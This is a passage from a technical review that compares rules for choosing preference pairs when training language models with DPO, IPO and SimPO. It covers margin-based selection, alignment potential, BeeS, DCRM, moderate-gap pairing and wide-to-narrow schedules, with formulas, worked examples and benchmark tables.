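DRTS beat random selection by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. Retraining with different seeds changed the averages by about 1.1 points for IPO and 1.5 for SimPO, so DRTS's lead with SimPO could be noise. SimPO on random pairs beat DPO on the best selected pairs, so a developer with plenty of labels might gain more from changing the loss than the acquisition rule. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best results with far fewer pairs than random selection needed, which matters more when labels are expensive.

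AlpacaEval 2 dominates these averages even more with IPO than with DPO. Random pairs raised its score by 41.5 points but lowered IFEval by 9.9, while DRTS raised both. With InfoMax, the policy collapsed, and its GSM8K score fell from 75.8 per cent to almost zero.

### Near-ties and replications

None of the nine methods picks the pair with the smallest predicted margin, so the experiment doesn't test the low-margin rule directly. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come closest, because the judge's scores for the two responses they picked differed by only 0.27 and 0.18 points on average, compared with 0.96 for random pairs. Both methods did worse than random selection when used with DPO.

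However, these ties were between excellent answers, whereas a smallest-margin rule accepts ties at any level of quality. The policy was also learning from models much stronger than itself. Geng and colleagues found that pairs of responses from stronger models can make a policy worse, whereas the policy wrote both responses in the experiment where Yang and colleagues found small margins best. Label consistency can't explain the difference, because both experiments used a fixed model whose scores decide even near-ties. With the IPO loss, near-ties could still be useful. Double Thompson sampling did about as well as random selection, although MaxMinLCB, whose gaps were only slightly smaller, gained almost nothing.

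All the labels came from one judge model. In the researchers' checks, it agreed with the existing UltraFeedback labels on 76.7 per cent of pairs and with human annotators on 62.7 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons. It is one of the thirty models and belongs to the same family as seven others, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. The choice of judge affected training in early experiments, where policies trained on labels from a Skywork reward model were significantly worse, even though that model scored 83.9 per cent on RewardBench 2 against the judge's 74.4.

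As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with other judges or with people. In the nearest comparison, Oh and colleagues tested a different high-margin rule on the policy's own responses and found no consistent benefit. The weak result with the 15 largest models suggests that the two findings are compatible, since a high-margin rule has few large differences in quality to select when all the candidates are about equally good.

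## Rules that combine margins

A pair can have a large explicit margin and a small implicit one, as A and D do in the four-response example, so advice to label high-margin pairs doesn't always conflict with advice to label low-margin pairs. Some rules select pairs of this kind. Others combine a margin with a different measurement, such as how much the two texts differ.

### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues subtract one margin from the other and call the result alignment potential:

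alignment potential = explicit margin − implicit margin.

The idea comes from the exact solution behind DPO. Because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels between two responses, the ideal policy satisfies

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = r*(x, A) − r*(x, B),

where r* is the implied reward under the ideal policy. A policy that has finished learning therefore has implied margins equal to the reward margins. For any other policy, with implied rewards r′, the distance left to cover on a pair is

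|(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) − (r′(x, A) − r′(x, B))|.

Nobody observes the true reward, so Huang and colleagues replace r with a reward model's score. They also drop the absolute value and always subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen response's. DPO keeps increasing the implied margin, so a pair whose implied margin has already passed the target needs no more training and should get a low score.

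This signed version can prioritise mislabelled pairs, such as the one mentioned earlier. The prompt contained a film's plot, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to reply "No answer" if the plot didn't include the answer, which it didn't. The reward model nevertheless scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than "No answer", while the policy's margin was 5.5 in favour of "No answer". The signed gap is 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the rule would give this pair high priority for training. Taking the absolute value of each margin gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3, so the rule would exclude the pair.

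A drawback of restoring the absolute values is that the pair would also have scored 0.7 if the reward model had been right and the policy wrong, even though it would then have corrected a confident mistake. Huang and colleagues compared the two versions by selecting the top 10 per cent of pairs with each and asking GPT-4 to judge 1,000 of them. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often on the pairs that the absolute version selected. This supports using the absolute values when a reward model supplies the labels. A developer who pays people to label pairs might prefer to send them the conflicting ones, since a human label would help to settle whether the policy or the reward model is wrong.

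### The weight on the implicit margin

The implicit margin contains β, so β decides how much each margin counts. Write e for the explicit margin and l for the absolute difference between the two log ratios, which makes the score e − βl. Suppose one pair has e = 4 and l = 3, and another has e = 1 and l = 0.5. The first pair scores higher if

4 − 3β > 1 − 0.5β,

which holds while β is below 1.2. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes high-margin selection by the reward model's scores. As β grows very large, it becomes low-margin selection by the policy's implied rewards.

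In their experiments, Huang and colleagues divided each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiplied the implicit margin by a weight, α. They set α to 2.5 for two of their three datasets and to 1.0 for the third. At 2.5, an implicit margin that is 0.4 standard deviations smaller makes up for an explicit margin that is one standard deviation smaller, so the rule gave more weight to a small implicit margin than to a large explicit one. They acknowledge the need to tune α as a limitation. Neither single-margin rule has a similar setting.

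The derivation also fits the tested rule only loosely. DPO's implied rewards start at zero, so following the theory with those rewards would mean first choosing the pairs with the widest explicit margins. Huang and colleagues used SimPO's reward instead, and the DPO solution does not imply that this reward should match the reward model's scores.

### Tests of alignment potential

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, they started from an existing dataset of its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. With each rule, they selected the best 40 per cent of pairs (about 24,000) and trained on them with SimPO. Compared with a random 40 per cent, selecting by alignment potential raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and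 the Arena-Hard win rate by 4.7 and 7.1 points. It also beat both single-margin rules on every benchmark, including when PairRM's labels replaced ArmoRM's for Llama and when DPO replaced SimPO for Gemma.

Each pair in these datasets consisted of the best and worst of five responses, so the pairs had already been selected once for high margin. A low explicit margin therefore means that even the best and worst responses scored similarly.

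A second experiment shows how much the implicit margin adds. Huang and colleagues trained each model on pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts plus 10,000 additional pairs. The additional pairs came from either more UltraFeedback prompts or prompts the model had rewritten. For the rewritten prompts, they used one of two rules to select among the results. Each cell gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, then the Arena-Hard win rate.

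| Model and loss | More UltraFeedback prompts | Largest explicit margins | Alignment potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 42.7 / 35.0 | 40.0 / 31.4 | 42.8 / 35.4 |
| Llama, SimPO | 35.8 / 28.5 | 41.1 / 32.6 | 43.8 / 34.6 |
| Gemma, DPO | 62.6 / 56.4 | 63.3 / 56.0 | 63.9 / 56.6 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 66.4 / 53.5 | 66.8 / 61.0 | 66.9 / 60.9 |

Subtracting the implicit margin helped Llama by 2 to 4 points and made almost no difference to Gemma. With DPO, unselected pairs from ordinary prompts did about as well as the selected ones.

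### What the convergence theorem covers

Huang and colleagues also prove that choosing the pair with the largest remaining distance more than halves the number of training steps. A response's error is the difference between its implied reward and its true reward. The policy is ideal when all of a prompt's responses have equal errors, so the variance of the errors measures how much remains to learn. With the best possible step size, training on a pair makes its two errors equal. If the prompt has ten possible responses, training on a random pair removes 10 per cent of the variance on average, and training on the pair whose errors differ most removes at least 20 per cent. In a simulation with ten responses, random selection needed about six times as many steps as choosing the pair whose errors differed most.

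The proof assumes that each response has its own parameter, so learning about one response doesn't change the probabilities of similar ones. It also assumes that the selector has access to the true rewards and revises its choice after every step, and that each update uses the exact preference probability, as if thousands of annotators had judged the pair. None of these assumptions holds for a developer with one noisy label per pair.

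The theorem also applies only to the original distance, not to alignment potential. Suppose the reward model favours A by 4 and the policy favours B by 3. The distance is 7, which might make this the first pair to train on, but the alignment potential is only 1. The two measures differ most on the policy's confident mistakes, where training should make the most progress according to the theorem.

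### Requiring several scores to agree

Deng and colleagues treat each margin as separate evidence about which response is better and look for pairs where the evidence agrees. Their method, called BeeS, computes the signed explicit and implicit margins of every pair, using a small DPO-trained model for the implicit ones, and converts each margin m into a probability that the label is correct:

p = (m − L) / (U − L),

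after moving any margin below L up to L and any margin above U down to U. They set L to −2 and choose U for each dataset so that a few extreme values don't stretch the scale. For two sources, the combined probability is

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)).

Suppose U is 6 for both margins. Two margins of 4 give p = 0.75 each and a combined probability of 0.9. If one margin falls to 0, its p falls to 0.25 and the combined probability to 0.5. The rule is strict because it counts a tie as evidence against the pair, so a tie from one source can cancel a high margin from the other. The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors. The weak correlation between explicit and implicit margins makes this more plausible, but both models could still share a bias towards long answers.

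Deng and colleagues justify the preference for large margins with an argument about noise. Random errors in the labels pull the learned reward weights towards zero, while selecting pairs with large observed margins pushes the weights up, because the error in those pairs tends to favour the chosen response. These two effects do not necessarily cancel.

The next table gives the win rates, judged by GPT-4, of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 pairs chosen by each rule. "Near zero" means a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1.

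| Pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Explicit margin near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most positive explicit margin | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Most positive implicit margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The whole dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

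Each margin used alone did worse than random selection on one of the three datasets, while BeeS did well on all of them. On AlpacaEval 2, with 6,000 pairs and two versions of Llama 3 8B, BeeS beat the better single margin by only 0.2 to 1.3 points of length-controlled win rate, but beat the worse one by 2.7 to 3.8. So its main benefit is that developers don't have to know in advance which margin will work better.

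The near-zero rows are also direct evidence about low-margin acquisition. A margin between −1 and 1 is small whichever response the annotator prefers, so a developer could have picked these pairs before labelling them. These pairs did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, although the differences on the summaries could be noise. Yang and colleagues found the opposite for small implicit margins, but their policy generated the responses itself and a fixed reward model labelled them consistently.

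Training on a subset of clear-cut pairs can also be unstable. When Deng and colleagues lowered β to 0.01 and trained Mistral 7B for two passes on 6,000 pairs with large positive margins, the model sometimes produced chaotic text, and its win rate fell by more than 10 points. The log probability of the chosen responses had dropped from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600, so the margin grew much wider even though the chosen responses became much less likely. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented the problem.

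### Reward difference per unit of change

The widest explicit margins often join texts that differ in every respect, including length and tone. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose to divide the reward difference by the total difference between the responses. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1),

where r is the reward-model score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The edit distance e counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log probabilities under the reference model.

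Suppose A and D have an edit distance of 190 and log probabilities of −240 and −100. Their score is 0.482 / 331, or about 0.0015. A second pair consists of A and a copy of A with one factual error, which lowers the reward by 1.0. If the edit distance is 10 and the log probabilities differ by 5, the score is 0.231 / 16, or about 0.014. The second pair scores about ten times as high because nearly all of the difference between its two texts is worth learning.

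The formula can go too far in this direction. A copy with two changed words and a reward difference of only 0.05 would score about 0.003 if the log probabilities differed by 1, twice the score of the pair A and D. The result also depends on the reward model's scale. ArmoRM's average score differences in these datasets are between 0.01 and 0.04, where σ(r) is almost a straight line. With scores like those in the example, the curve flattens, and a difference of 8 counts for hardly more than a difference of 4.

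Huang and Goyal wanted to avoid the stylistic shortcuts that models can learn from pairs with wide gaps. In a pilot study, they always took the chosen response from Gemma 2 9B and the rejected one from Mistral 7B. After DPO on these pairs, a Llama 2 model used more emojis, and its raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4 to 9.0 per cent.

They tested DCRM as a selection rule by sampling five responses per prompt from one or two models and choosing the pair with the highest score. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after DPO, first for choosing the pair with the largest explicit margin from the same responses, then for choosing by DCRM.

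| Policy | Own responses | Mistral 7B's responses | One response from each of two other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.4 / 22.4 | 15.5 / 17.4 | 16.2 / 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 / 24.8 | 19.4 / 21.7 | 21.7 / 24.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 27.0 / 28.1 | 23.0 / 26.7 | 24.4 / 26.1 |

DCRM was ahead or level in all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average, though it was slightly behind on Arena-Hard in two of them. The selected pairs still had fairly wide gaps. For Llama 3.2's own responses, the average reward difference fell by 15 per cent, while the average difference in log probability fell by almost half.

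The reward difference matters most in the DCRM formula. When Huang and Goyal removed it and picked the two most similar responses, Llama 2's win rate was 14.8 per cent, only slightly above the 12.6 per cent it had before training. This supports the earlier warning about near-copies. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.0 per cent but lowered the Arena-Hard result. Without the edit distance, the formula favours pairs whose reward difference is large relative to their difference in log probability. Alignment potential, as Huang and colleagues computed it, favours nearly the same pairs, but it subtracts the difference in log probability instead of dividing by it, and it averages the log probability over the tokens.

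Across whole datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison because the policy's own responses tend to have high DCRM values and to make good training data, so the correlation may partly reflect the source of the responses.

### Wide gaps that stop short of the extremes

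Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that generating more responses per prompt doesn't help a high-margin rule, even though it gives the rule better and worse extremes to choose from. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the best and worst of the policy's own responses, as scored by ArmoRM. As they raised the number of samples from 5 to 200, performance fluctuated or declined.

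To find a better pairing, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each prompt's 200 scores. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 policies for each of the four models.

The best results came from a chosen response at μ + 2σ or the maximum and a rejected response at μ − 2σ. For the instruction-tuned Llama, pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 48.2 per cent, about 3 points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Small gaps did badly even when both responses were good. Moving the rejected response up to μ + σ lowered the win rate to 34.6 per cent. This 13.6-point drop is far larger than the 2.9-point effect of the rejected response that Pan and colleagues measured on a different policy.

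Whether a gap is "moderate" depends on how many responses are sampled. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 200 responses are about 5.5 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of five are only about 2.3 apart. The gap that worked best, 4 standard deviations, falls between the two. A developer who samples five or eight responses can therefore pair the best and worst without running into the problem.

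For practical use, Xiao and colleagues pair the best of all n responses with the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but under a normal distribution it lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With 200 samples, the best response lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the rule roughly reproduces the gap of 4 standard deviations, but the rejected response sits higher than μ − 2σ.

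With 400 samples, this rule gave the instruction-tuned Llama a win rate of 49.1 per cent, compared with 42.0 per cent for pairing the best and worst of the 400. The published result for pairing the best and worst of five is 48.2 per cent, so most of the rule's advantage comes from avoiding the drop in win rate that the extra samples would otherwise cause. On Arena-Hard, the rule scored 37.3 per cent, and the published five-sample result is 35.2 per cent.

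Pairs of the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the worst of 200 samples is often a broken response, such as one that stops midway, and is easy to recognise for reasons that don't apply to ordinary answers.

### From wide gaps to narrow ones

A fixed rule treats the first label and the ten-thousandth alike. A wide-to-narrow schedule starts with clear contrasts and moves to closer pairs as the policy improves. In a simple version with T rounds, the developer selects in round t the pairs whose explicit margin is closest to

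target = w − (w − n)(t − 1) / (T − 1),

where w is the widest gap and n the narrowest. With w = 4, n = 0.2 and three rounds, the targets are 4.0, 2.1 and 0.2. In the four-response example, these select A and D, then one of the two pairs with a gap of 2.0, and finally A and B.

Alignment potential can produce such a schedule without set targets if the developer recomputes it every round. If two pairs have explicit margins of 4 and 1 and no implicit margin yet, the rule selects the wide pair first. If training then raises the wide pair's implicit margin to 3.5 and the narrow pair's to 0.2, their scores become 0.5 and 0.8, and the rule selects the narrow pair. When Huang and colleagues repeated selection and training over several rounds, the policy kept improving and beat one trained on unselected pairs, but the comparison doesn't show whether a narrowing gap contributed.

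Other evidence for starting with wide-margin pairs is indirect. The results of Muldrew et al., Yang et al. and Pukdee et al. are all consistent with such a schedule, but each study tested a fixed rule, and the experiments differ in too many other ways to be treated as the early and late stages of one training run.

Gao and colleagues saw performance drop on the hardest pairs, which may be a reason to stop such a schedule early, though the drop may be weak evidence about near-ties with correct labels.

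### What each rule needs before labelling

Alignment potential, DCRM and moderate-gap pairing can all run before anyone labels the candidate pairs, because they don't depend on which response the annotator will prefer. But all three need a trusted reward model, which itself needs earlier labels. BeeS uses signed margins, so it needs a label for each pair as well as a reward model. In repeated rounds of training, Deng and colleagues used the reward model to label the pairs and kept 5,000 of 20,000 per round. After three rounds, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 32.3 per cent, compared with 29.0 per cent when trained on all the pairs.

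The entropy-then-margin rule needs no reward model but has no implicit margins to rank in the first round. DRTS and DeltaUCB retrain their reward ensembles as labels arrive, so they depend less on a finished reward model.

The experiments with the combined rules used labels that either came from a reward model or already existed. They show that a well-chosen subset can train a better policy, but not how many human labels these rules would save. A reward model good enough to find pairs with a clear winner can usually label those pairs too. Human labels are most useful where the reward model's scores are unreliable, but a rule that relies on the explicit margin also works worst there.

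| Rule | Inputs | Main cost | Becomes high-margin selection when | Becomes low-margin selection when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment potential | Reward-model scores, response probabilities, a weight | Tuning the weight | β is close to zero, or DPO's implied rewards are still zero (explicit margin) | β is very large (implicit margin) |
| BeeS | Reward-model scores, a small DPO-trained model, a label for each pair | Labelling every candidate | Only one source supplies margins (that source's signed margin) | Never |
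| DCRM | Reward-model scores, both texts, reference-model probabilities | Comparing every pair of responses | All pairs are equally far apart in text and probability (explicit margin) | Reward differences and edit distances are equal (difference in log probability) |
| Moderate-gap pairing | Reward-model scores for many responses | Generating up to 400 responses per prompt | It has only five responses to choose from (explicit margin) | Never |
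| Wide-to-narrow schedule | Reward-model scores, a target for each round | Labelling and training in rounds | The target is at its widest, in the first round (explicit margin) | The target is near zero, in the last round (explicit margin) |
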